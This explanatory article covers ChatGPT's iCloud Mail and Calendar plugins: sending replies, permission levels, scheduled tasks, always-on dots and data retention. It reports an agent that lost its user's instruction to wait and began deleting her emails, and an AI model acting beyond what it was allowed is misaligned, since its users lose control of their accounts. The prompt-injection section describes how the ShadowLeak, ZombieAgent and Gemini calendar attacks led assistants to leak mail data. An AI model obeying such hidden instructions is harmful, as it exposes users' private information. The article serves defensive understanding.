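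The extension lets software tell the server not to send these messages, but someone then has to inform the guests another way. A user who only wants to block out time can ask for an event "with no guests".

### Sending the reply

ChatGPT should send the reply last, because the user can correct a calendar entry but can't reliably take back an email. It might write, "Thank you. I confirm my appointment on Friday 11 December 2026 at 2.30pm." Spelling out the month gives the practice a chance to notice if ChatGPT misread the date.

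With SMTP, the software gives Apple's outgoing server the sender's address, the recipient's address and the text. It also includes the identifier of the original email, so that mail programs show the reply in the same conversation. The software has to choose the recipient carefully, because an email can specify a reply address that differs from the one it came from. Many appointment systems send from an address that nobody reads. A reply to such an address wouldn't confirm the appointment, and the user might have to click a link instead. Some people also give different companies different iCloud addresses. If the reply came from the user's main address, the practice might not match it to the patient.

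If the user asked ChatGPT to "email Dr Patel" and there was no earlier message to reply to, the software would first need to look up the address, probably through CardDAV. A search for "Patel" could return both the dentist and a colleague, and the model would have to choose one or ask the user which to email.

Once Apple's server accepts the message, the software can report that it has sent the reply, but the message may still not be delivered. If the practice's mailbox is full, an error message may arrive in the user's inbox minutes or hours later, after ChatGPT has said the task is done. SMTP doesn't put a copy in the Sent folder, so a mail program normally saves one there through IMAP.

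A lost connection is harder to handle when sending email than when changing the calendar. SMTP has no general way to tell a server to ignore a message it has already accepted, so retrying can send the email twice. A duplicate confirmation would hardly matter to the practice, but a duplicate order or complaint could cause trouble.

Apple also limits how much mail an account can send. The limits have long been 1,000 messages and 1,000 recipients a day, with up to 500 recipients and 20 megabytes per message. They could stop someone who asks ChatGPT to write to a large mailing list. OpenAI says that using an app may count towards both the user's ChatGPT allowance and any limits the provider sets.

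### What the plugins cannot reach

The iCloud plugins give ChatGPT access only to what is in the iCloud account. If Harbour Dental wrote to the user's Gmail address, ChatGPT would not find the message, even if the iPhone's Mail app shows it alongside the iCloud mail. The user would have to connect Gmail to ChatGPT separately.

The restriction to iCloud is easier to overlook with calendars. iMagazine describes the Calendar plugin as working with events that appear in the iPhone's Calendar app, but that app can also show calendars from Google or an employer. According to TecStudio, ChatGPT sees only the iCloud account, whichever app the user has. An answer such as "you're free at 14:30" would therefore mean only that the iCloud calendars are empty then. Someone who keeps work meetings in Outlook could end up with an appointment that conflicts with one.

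The plugins can look up a contact, but OpenAI lists no function for adding the practice's new phone number to the address book or "bring the insurance card" to Apple's Reminders app. The user could ask ChatGPT to put that reminder in the calendar event instead. Open Skill Index lists reminders and contacts among the things Pear can manage, so Apple's systems don't seem to rule out such functions completely.

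ChatGPT may not be able to react when a new iCloud email arrives. OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that start automatically after certain events, and its examples include new messages in Gmail and Slack but not in iCloud. OpenAI doesn't say the list is complete, so iCloud may work too. For tasks that run at a fixed time instead, Cult of Mac, which iMagazine cites, suggests having ChatGPT summarise unread iCloud mail every morning, prioritise it and propose replies.

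### How reliable the plugins are

OpenAI's announcement gives no success rate for the iCloud plugins, and the October launch reports include no systematic test of them. The closest official evidence is about other services. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* presents finding emails, drafting replies, checking availability and creating events as ordinary uses of the Gmail and Google Calendar plugins, but gives no success rates. For Outlook, OpenAI warns that a calendar search may not include every matching event, so a check for clashes could show a busy time as free.

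A long request is more likely to fail than any one of its steps. The dentist request has about six: finding the right email, reading the date, converting the time, checking for clashes, saving the event and sending the reply. If each step succeeded 98% of the time and the errors were independent, all six would succeed about 89% of the time. At 95% per step, that would fall to about 74%. These percentages are hypothetical, not measurements of ChatGPT. A capable model can do better than this calculation implies because it can recover from a failed search by trying another, as it did with "dental".

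Results may differ between plans because they use different models. According to OpenAI, from October 2026 ordinary chats used GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans. On 16 October, OpenAI said GPT-6 Pro had become better at using plugins and tools, but published no figures. A plugin's design also affects results. To improve accuracy, OpenAI suggests that developers make fewer than 20 tools available at the start. By that guideline, the Pear plugin should load some of its 34 tools only when the model needs them.

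When an app can't find something, OpenAI recommends checking that the right account is connected, then starting a new chat and asking for one specific task. Splitting the dentist request into single tasks also gives the user a chance to catch errors. They could first ask ChatGPT to find the email and state the date, time and time zone, and ask for the calendar entry and the reply only once those details are right. ChatGPT may also ask for approval before it acts, depending on the user's settings. Afterwards, the user can check the calendar and the Sent folder, which are more reliable than ChatGPT's report that it has finished.

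## When ChatGPT asks first and when it acts alone

By default, ChatGPT can probably read a connected iCloud account without asking, and it will usually ask before sending an email. This follows from OpenAI's general rules for connected apps, which don't mention iCloud. The user can make the rules stricter or looser, and an employer can override them in a company account.

### The four permission levels

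In its setup instructions, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may request approval" before it reads information or takes an action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives the detailed rules and describes four permission levels.

| Permission level | Reading | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Doesn't ask if the risk is low | Doesn't ask if the risk is low; otherwise may ask or refuse |
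| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

"Allow low-risk actions" is the default unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI doesn't publish a full list of low-risk actions, but it says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email or invitation, making a purchase, and creating, editing or deleting "a file or record".

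Sending iCloud mail is clearly an action that may need review. Searching the inbox probably isn't, although a search that exposes medical or financial details might be. Calendar changes are harder to classify. If an appointment counts as a record, ChatGPT would ask before adding a dentist's visit, but OpenAI could instead treat a private event as low-risk.

Other plugins suggest that ChatGPT tends to ask first. Todoist, which makes a to-do list app, says ChatGPT asks for confirmation before changing anything through the Todoist plugin. The TechRadar reviewer who sent a message through ChatGPT also had to click Allow first. These cases don't prove that the iCloud plugins work the same way.

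Users can change the default in Settings, under Plugins and then Permissions. Some connected accounts also have their own setting, so a person might choose "Always ask" for mail and leave the calendar on the default. "Allow all actions" isn't in the standard account-wide menu, but OpenAI may offer it for a single app or account. These settings matter particularly for iCloud because Apple offers no read-only password.

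### Approving an action once or permanently

When ChatGPT needs approval, it shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. The user can refuse or allow the action once. Depending on the account, the card may also offer to allow future low-risk actions, or to "Always allow" supported actions without further prompts.

OpenAI limits the last option to personal accounts that the user explicitly connected, and doesn't offer it for actions that need additional safety review. It doesn't say whether sending iCloud mail is one of them. If it isn't, choosing that option for a harmless reply to the dentist could also let ChatGPT send later emails to other people without asking.

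According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), when an action needs approval during a voice conversation, the user has to review it on the screen. Someone who dictates an email while walking may therefore have to stop and look at the phone before ChatGPT sends it.

### The narrower choice in Apple Messages

OpenAI has published more specific rules for its Apple Messages plugin. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that, by default, the user approves both the message and its recipients, and can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat".

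The permanent permission covers a single conversation, so a person could let ChatGPT text a partner about dinner without asking and still review every message to a landlord. OpenAI's general app settings apply to a connected account, and OpenAI doesn't describe a similar choice for individual email correspondents.

OpenAI warns that permanent approval removes the last review before a message goes out. To restore that review, the user opens Computer use in Settings, selects Manage next to Messages, and removes the chat from the "Always allowed to send" list.

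The Messages plugin also has a known fault. If a task has "Full access", or the user has otherwise turned off approval prompts, the plugin may be unable to show the confirmation it needs to send a message. ChatGPT then probably fails to send the message, rather than sending it without permission. OpenAI recommends switching the task to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me". There is no particular reason to expect the same fault in the iCloud plugins, because they don't control an app on the Mac.

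### What an employer can switch off

Administrators have broader controls than individual users. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that new plugins and apps are generally off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. So the iCloud plugins are probably unavailable there until an administrator enables them. Administrators of Business workspaces instead have to disable the apps they don't want.

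Enterprise and Edu administrators can also limit access by role. For example, a company could let only executive assistants use the Calendar plugin.

Administrators can switch off individual actions in some apps, including Outlook. If the iCloud apps support this, administrators could let staff search iCloud mail through ChatGPT but not send it. This is stronger than an approval prompt because an employee can't click past it. Administrators can also decide whether actions that OpenAI adds later start switched on, or allow only new read actions. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the iCloud apps have these controls.

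The workspace's permission level determines when ChatGPT asks before using anything still enabled. Members of a managed workspace can't permanently choose "Always allow", so they can't use it to remove the prompts for themselves.

Where the feature is available, Enterprise administrators can also keep ChatGPT from reading Outlook messages with selected sensitivity labels, such as a company's label for confidential mail. OpenAI lists similar content controls for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams, but none for iCloud, where one like Outlook's would be useful.

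These settings apply to the company's ChatGPT workspace. An employee could still connect a personal iCloud mailbox, including any work messages in it, to a separate personal ChatGPT account.

### Scheduled tasks

A user might schedule a morning summary of unread mail by writing, "Every weekday at 7:30, summarise my unread iCloud mail and list anything that needs a reply today."

According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Free users can run a recurring task no more than once a day and choose a general period, such as the morning, instead of an exact time. Paid plans allow exact times and tasks that repeat as often as every hour. The number of active tasks also depends on the plan:

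- Free and Go allow 3.
- Plus allows 5.
- Business and Edu allow 10.
- Pro and Enterprise allow 15.

If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Summarizing the inbox only requires reading it, so the task should normally run unattended with the default settings. "Always ask" is safer, but the user could wake up to a permission request instead of a summary. If the instructions also tell ChatGPT to answer routine messages, the task will probably pause before sending the first reply.

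The risk is greater if the user has permanently allowed ChatGPT to send mail. ChatGPT could then misread a message during a task and send a wrong reply while the user is asleep, and a recurring task could repeat the mistake the next day. The user can avoid this by asking only for suggested replies in the summary.

If a new iCloud email can't start a task, paying users can instead set up a monitoring task, which checks for changes and notifies the user when it finds something relevant. OpenAI's example is an hourly check of Gmail for delivered packages. If the same kind of task works with iCloud, it could check every hour for an email from Harbour Dental, though the user might learn of a changed appointment almost an hour after the email arrives.

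### What dots can do without a request

A dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents, can decide that something in the user's apps deserves attention. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, Android Authority, 2026).

OpenAI first offered dots to some Pro and Business Premium users, with a trial for Enterprise. On 2 December 2026 it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that dots are now available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and are on by default in Enterprise workspaces. Free and Go users can connect iCloud but don't have dots.

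Between conversations, a dot can read connected apps to look for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. The tools it uses for this are read-only, as Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a post on the blog of this+that, a company that sells its own assistant. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can also run scheduled checks.

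Reynar quotes an OpenAI example in which a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved it. With iCloud, a dot might find the email rescheduling the dentist's appointment and suggest a new calendar entry before the user has read the message.

The read-only limit covers only background research. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users define what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check before a dot acts. The general article on app permissions doesn't mention dots, so someone who has set the Mail plugin to ask before every change in ordinary chats should also check the dot's own rules.

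Dots probably work with the iCloud plugins, but this isn't officially confirmed. Launch-day reports disagreed, with MacRumors saying that they could. The next day, OpenAI announced that people could text their dot and that it would have the same plugins by text as in the ChatGPT app, but didn't mention iCloud. A user can check by connecting the Calendar plugin and asking the dot for the next event in an iCloud calendar.

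### Why a dot can't approve its own purchase

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026, lets a dot pay with a card the user has saved and has a stricter approval step. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user first reviews the merchant, items, total and selected card, then authorises the purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID or Touch ID.

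A dot can choose a sweater and fill in the order, but the user must approve the purchase with their face or fingerprint. Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI first offered Wallet to Pro subscribers in the United States, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it was extended to American Plus users on 2 December.

OpenAI doesn't describe a biometric check for sending iCloud mail. Requiring one for every email would be tiresome, but it might be reasonable when the user is accepting a contract by email or writing to hundreds of people.

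### What approvals catch and what they miss

Approval works well when the user can see the mistake on the card. If ChatGPT addresses a reply to the wrong Patel, the user can notice the name and refuse. The user can also catch a rude sentence or a wrong date if the card shows the full text.

Other mistakes don't appear in the proposed action. If ChatGPT has found only Harbour Dental's first email, a user who doesn't know about the newer one has no reason to refuse a reply confirming 4 December. A short description can also leave out an important consequence. The user can't tell from "Move team call to 16:00" whether ChatGPT will change one call or every future call, or whether six colleagues will receive a notice.

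Frequent prompts can make people less careful as well. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, but less than a quarter of those about malware and phishing.

Anthropic, the company behind the AI assistant Claude, reported similar evidence about AI agents in 2026. Users of its coding tool approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the proposed actions may have been fine, but a person who approves nearly everything can easily stop reading the details. It makes sense to let ChatGPT search without asking, so that prompts are rarer and concern actions that matter.

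Where the approval rule is kept also matters, as a widely reported accident in February 2026 showed. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that she had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she agreed. The same instructions had worked on a small test inbox.

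Her real inbox was much larger. By her account, the agent had to condense its earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait. It began deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer. News reports relied on her posts, so she is the only source for the details, but the explanation is plausible. Language models can only work with a limited amount of text at once, and a summary of a long conversation can omit an important instruction.

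Yue relied on an instruction in the conversation, whereas ChatGPT's permission levels are account settings, so software outside the model can presumably enforce them even if the model loses track of what the user said. Someone who wants to review every change should choose "Allow read actions" rather than rely on typing "ask me first". OpenAI also warns against vague requests in ChatGPT's agent mode, such as "Check my email and handle everything."

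### Which actions the user can undo

The best permission level depends partly on how easily the user could fix a mistake. The table applies this to iCloud actions, including deletion, which the plugins may not support.

| Action | How easily the user can undo it |
|---|---|
| Reading | Leaves the content of the account unchanged, but the user can't make ChatGPT "unread" a private message |
| Drafting | Easy: the user edits or deletes the draft |
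| Editing an event | Usually easy if the user remembers the old details, but guests may already have received an update |
| Deleting | Possible if the item is still in a trash folder or a backup; otherwise it may be permanent |
| Sending | Not reliably possible once Apple's server has accepted the message |

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need review include both editing a record and sending an email, but mistakes in the two can have very different consequences. If ChatGPT puts a private lunch at the wrong time, the user can fix it in a few seconds, but if it emails a salary list to the wrong person, asking them to delete it may not help.

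For an important message, the user can ask ChatGPT to save a draft, then open and send it in a mail program. This takes a little longer than clicking Allow, but the user sees the complete message, its recipients and any attachments before sending it.

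## What a hostile email or invitation could do

A hostile email could lead ChatGPT to do something the user never asked for, such as sending private messages to a stranger. This is called prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. In 2025 security researchers used the method against ChatGPT's Gmail connection and Google's Gemini assistant. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws they reported, and Google has added defences. Newer models resist most attacks in tests, but no known defence stops all of them.

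### Why a model can take an email for an instruction

Anyone who knows an iCloud address can send it an email containing any text. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the model receives the request and the emails as one stream of text. ChatGPT's software can label where each email begins and ends, but a sender can imitate such labels, so the model still has to judge from the meaning of the text which instructions come from the user.

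Telling ChatGPT to ignore every instruction in an email would also stop it from doing things the user wants, such as replying to confirm when Harbour Dental's message asks the patient to. A forged message could ask for a reply with the patient's date of birth and insurance number. The two requests look alike, but they differ in whether the user would want that information to go to that sender.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, a paper by Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian, takes a similar view, according to the security guide *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*. The paper analyses the problem through contextual integrity, the idea that whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information depends on the setting.

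The user may never see the hostile text, because an email can hide it in white letters on a white background or in tiny type at the end of a long thread. The model still reads it like any other text. Calendar invitations carry the same risk because the sender writes the title and notes. Even asking "What's on this week?" could lead the model to read text written by a stranger.

### Why the Mail plugin is a sensitive combination

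An injected instruction can do only limited harm if the model has nothing private to read and no way to send anything out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the danger in terms of a "source", through which an attacker influences the system, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

The iCloud Mail plugin gives ChatGPT access to a mailbox that may hold medical letters, bills and password-reset links for other accounts. Strangers can add text to that mailbox, and the plugin can send email. In principle, a stranger could therefore send a single email instructing ChatGPT to find a bank letter and forward it, and the attack would need no other plugin.

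The Calendar plugin has a milder version of the same combination. Appointments show where a person will be and whom they will meet, invitations bring in outside text, and events can carry information to their guests. If both plugins are on, an attacker could also use an invitation to try to access the person's mail.

ChatGPT's web browsing can also leak data. The address of a web page it opens can contain data, which whoever runs the website can then read in the record of visits.

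### The ShadowLeak attack on Gmail

The closest documented case used a web address in this way. *ShadowLeak*, a technical account by the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT's deep research mode when it had access to both Gmail and the web.

The researchers placed two emails in a test mailbox: an ordinary personnel message with an employee's name and address, and a hostile message that looked like a routine personnel task. The user then asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. ChatGPT read both messages, took the name and address from the first, and sent them to the researchers' server by opening a web page. It didn't ask for confirmation, and the user saw no sign of the leak.

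The early versions failed because ChatGPT recognised a plain request for personal data as malicious. The researchers then rewrote the email with claims of authority, urgency and false assurances about security. They report that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. Radware's shorter advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), says a simple version worked about half the time. OpenAI later published part of one such email and also reported a 50% success rate. The figures probably refer to different versions, but even 50% is high for an attack that needs only one email.

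The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it leave. Work done through the iCloud plugins also runs at least partly on remote servers, so security software on the user's Mac or iPhone probably couldn't detect a similar leak.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### How ZombieAgent got around the next defence

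OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from changing the links it opened, so that it couldn't attach private data to them. By late September, Radware's Zvika Babo had found a way to leak data through unchanged links. This follow-up attack, described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, worked when the user asked ChatGPT to do almost anything with Gmail.

Babo also extended the attack to later chats through ChatGPT's memory, the feature that keeps information between conversations. If the user gave ChatGPT a hostile file, instructions in it could enter memory and make ChatGPT leak data in those chats too. OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connected accounts apart, but its restriction worked only when ChatGPT used the connected account first. In another test, Radware changed a medical history in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

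The attack could also spread. ChatGPT would leak addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server would send the same hostile email to each one.

Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. The findings became public on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links from emails, with some exceptions, according to *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

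That fix addresses the route both attacks used. But the iCloud Mail plugin can also send messages through Apple's mail server, and a rule about opening links wouldn't necessarily cover those messages.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested attacks on Google's assistant, Gemini, using their own accounts. They put hostile text in the titles of calendar invitations, the subject lines of emails and the names of shared files. In a typical test, the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation's title along with the rest, and the title changed what Gemini did next.

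In one test Gemini deleted an event from the calendar. In others it sent out the titles of the user's meetings, started a video stream of the user through Zoom, and opened a window in a home with connected appliances. Some attacks took effect only when the user wrote something harmless, such as "thanks". The delay helped these attacks get around Google's rule that one part of the assistant couldn't directly start another.

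The paper lists 14 attack scenarios. A few are extrapolations, including an email that spreads from one victim to the next. The researchers scored each scenario for likelihood and possible damage and rated 73% as high to critical risks, although the ten they list in those categories are 71% of 14. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't measure how often such attacks happen. They rated deleting an event as a medium risk, because the user can easily restore it, and leaking email as critical.

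Nassi and colleagues informed Google on 22 February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" but treated the fixes as a high priority. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects injected instructions. The team estimated that its own proposed defences would lower every risk to medium or below, but this estimate is not a test of Gemini with Google's fixes in place.

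Google Calendar users can also choose whether their calendar shows invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those they have answered. The last option keeps the title of a stranger's invitation out of the calendar, but the invitation email can still reach the inbox. In its description of the iCloud Calendar plugin, OpenAI doesn't specify whether ChatGPT can read invitations the user hasn't answered.

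### How often attacks succeed now

OpenAI's newer models are much harder to fool than the ones Radware tested. Most of the evidence for this comes from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, meaning those in outside material such as emails. The other 0.21% succeeded, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score may not apply to the model that reads a user's mail, because ordinary chats on most paid plans were using GPT-6 Sol in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies that 2.87% of attacks on that model succeeded. If the tests are comparable, attacks on GPT-6 Sol worked almost 14 times as often as attacks on Astra.

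The security company Gray Swan's test is the closest to an independent one, though Gray Swan worked with OpenAI, which published the results. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. Astra's estimated chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In Anthropic's tests, the success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that no attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

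| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a screen, no added safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |

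These tests use different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a real breach. OpenAI has also released newer models since these tests, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

In the test most like a real mailbox, OpenAI gave dots running on Astra 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. In each run, 166 of the emails were attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. The software that wrote them had information about the dots' tools and their rules for asking permission. In a second test, the software revised its emails after each failure, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

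This is a strong result, but if each run counts as one trial, 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its rules and repeated some of the tests. It says the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques.

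### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's two GPT-6 figures.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
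| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.1% | 19% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 25% | 95% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. A model that detects one hostile email will probably detect a near copy too. At Claude's rate of 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives about a 95% chance of at least one success after 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts didn't help much in those.

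Attackers can also do better than the formula suggests, because they can learn from failed attempts. Radware's first emails all failed, but its last ones worked every time. An attacker could practise on their own ChatGPT account and send the victim only the finished version.

Attackers can also write to many people instead of to one person many times. Suppose ChatGPT reads one hostile email in each of 100,000 mailboxes. At a success rate of 0.21%, an average of 210 attacks would succeed. That average holds even if the outcomes aren't independent, but they could cluster, so that one email might fail in almost every mailbox while another succeeds in thousands.

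### What each defence stops and misses

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection against AI browsers might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The company therefore tries both to prevent attacks and to limit the damage if one succeeds.

OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* describes an automated attacker that finds weaknesses for OpenAI to use in training. Earlier models were highly vulnerable to this attacker. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because of training. But training can't cover every deception, and a newer model isn't always safer. VentureBeat noted that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of known attacks through connectors, down from 99.8% for its predecessor. OpenAI has since retired that test because it is too easy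 for recent models.

A filter can remove invisible text from an email or block a message that resembles a known attack, but it is much less useful against a polite, plausible request in visible text. OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is like detecting a lie without knowing the context. Filters can still contribute to a wider set of safeguards. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. That figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from filtering.

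**Limits on links and outgoing data.** OpenAI's Safe Url system checks whether ChatGPT would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This can work even after an attack has fooled the model. OpenAI says the system applies to links, searches and web pages, and that apps running inside ChatGPT have a similar check. OpenAI doesn't say whether the check covers the text of an email that ChatGPT sends through iCloud.

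The user's approval is an important barrier to unwanted outgoing iCloud mail. A request to email an unknown address when the user asked only for a summary is a clear warning sign. Approval doesn't protect against a false summary or a link to a fake login page in ChatGPT's answer, and there is no approval step if the user has permanently allowed sending.

Some approvals also depend on the model's own judgement, and a model that an attacker has fooled may not realise that it should ask. A permission setting that other software enforces doesn't have this weakness. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, and tested it in simulated office work full of ambiguous instructions. The policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with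 it.

**Separating reading from acting.** Radware recommends giving an assistant separate permissions and accounts for reading and for acting, so that a model that reads strangers' emails can't send any, whatever the emails contain. Apple's app-specific passwords don't allow this separation, so with iCloud it has to come from ChatGPT's controls. It also has to cover web access, because ShadowLeak only needed permission to read mail and open web pages, and blocking outgoing email wouldn't have stopped it. Nassi and colleagues similarly suggest that after an assistant has read outside material, it shouldn't start another tool unless the user confirms.

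Narrow requests reduce this risk. Asking ChatGPT only for Harbour Dental's latest email should expose the model to far fewer strangers' messages than asking it to deal with the whole inbox, and it makes an unrelated action easier to notice. A hostile email can still reach the model, because an attacker can forge a sender's name or take over a real account.

### No reported attack on the iCloud plugins

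As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of criminals or researchers attacking the iCloud plugins with prompt injection. News coverage has consisted mainly of launch reports such as Hall's.

This is only weak evidence that the plugins are safe, because they are less than six weeks old. Researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. ShadowLeak became public three months after Radware reported it, and ZombieAgent took more than three months. If someone had found a similar flaw in the iCloud plugins the day they were released, it might still be confidential.

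## Where the mail and calendar data goes

When ChatGPT reads an iCloud email, the text goes from Apple's servers to OpenAI's, and any of it kept in a saved chat stays there until the user deletes the chat. On personal plans, OpenAI may also train its models on the chat unless the user has turned this off. Apple can already read iCloud mail and calendars because it holds the encryption keys, so connecting ChatGPT gives a second company readable copies.

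### From Apple's servers to a saved chat

Apple stores the original email from Harbour Dental about the moved appointment. When the user asks about it, a copy of the text enters the model's context, the material it can use to write an answer. The answer is then saved in the chat history, possibly with some of the email's text.

Hesse reported that this processing isn't purely local and that information already in chats remains after the user disconnects iCloud. OpenAI's documents support both points, though they cover ChatGPT and its connected apps in general. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* states that disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't delete conversations that used its data. Deleting the dentist's email from iCloud presumably wouldn't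 remove the copy in the chat either.

OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may use details from a conversation to write a web search. If a user asks how to get to the dentist, for example, the practice's name could go from an email into the search query. OpenAI blocks web access for some connected sources but doesn't specify whether iCloud is one of them.

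ChatGPT can also use connected data to suggest prompts before the user asks anything. The user can turn this off under Suggested prompts in the Personalization settings.

### How long OpenAI keeps it

The table combines the periods in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* with those in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

| Location | How long the information stays | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
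| Saved or archived chat | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | Delete the chat |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Automatic, unless the user saves the chat |
| File in Library or Space | Until the user deletes it | Delete the file separately |
| Saved memory | Until the user deletes it, with logs for up to 30 more days | Delete the memory and the original chat |

OpenAI can keep a deleted chat for longer than 30 days for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the details that link the chat to the user's account.

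Deleting a chat does not delete files that ChatGPT saved to Library, such as a spreadsheet of a year's bills collected from the mailbox.

A temporary chat doesn't appear in the chat history, create memories or contribute to training. The user has to decide at the start whether to personalise it, and the "Unpersonalized" option turns off plugins as well as existing memories. Anyone who wants to ask about iCloud mail in a temporary chat therefore has to leave personalisation on.

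### What can enter ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI says that Memory can use content from connected apps. It gives Gmail as an example but doesn't mention iCloud. If iCloud works the same way, ChatGPT might learn from the dentist request that the user is a patient at Harbour Dental and bring this up weeks later in another chat.

Some app calls and sensitive sources prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories, but OpenAI doesn't list them. OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. This training should help with a medical letter, but depends on the model recognising what is sensitive. An email about a friend's divorce or a colleague's debts may be harder to classify.

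A Sources list may appear below an answer and show which email or past chat contributed to it, but the list can be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but doesn't delete the original chat or email. Turning Memory off doesn't delete past chats or disconnect iCloud.

### Training on personal and company plans

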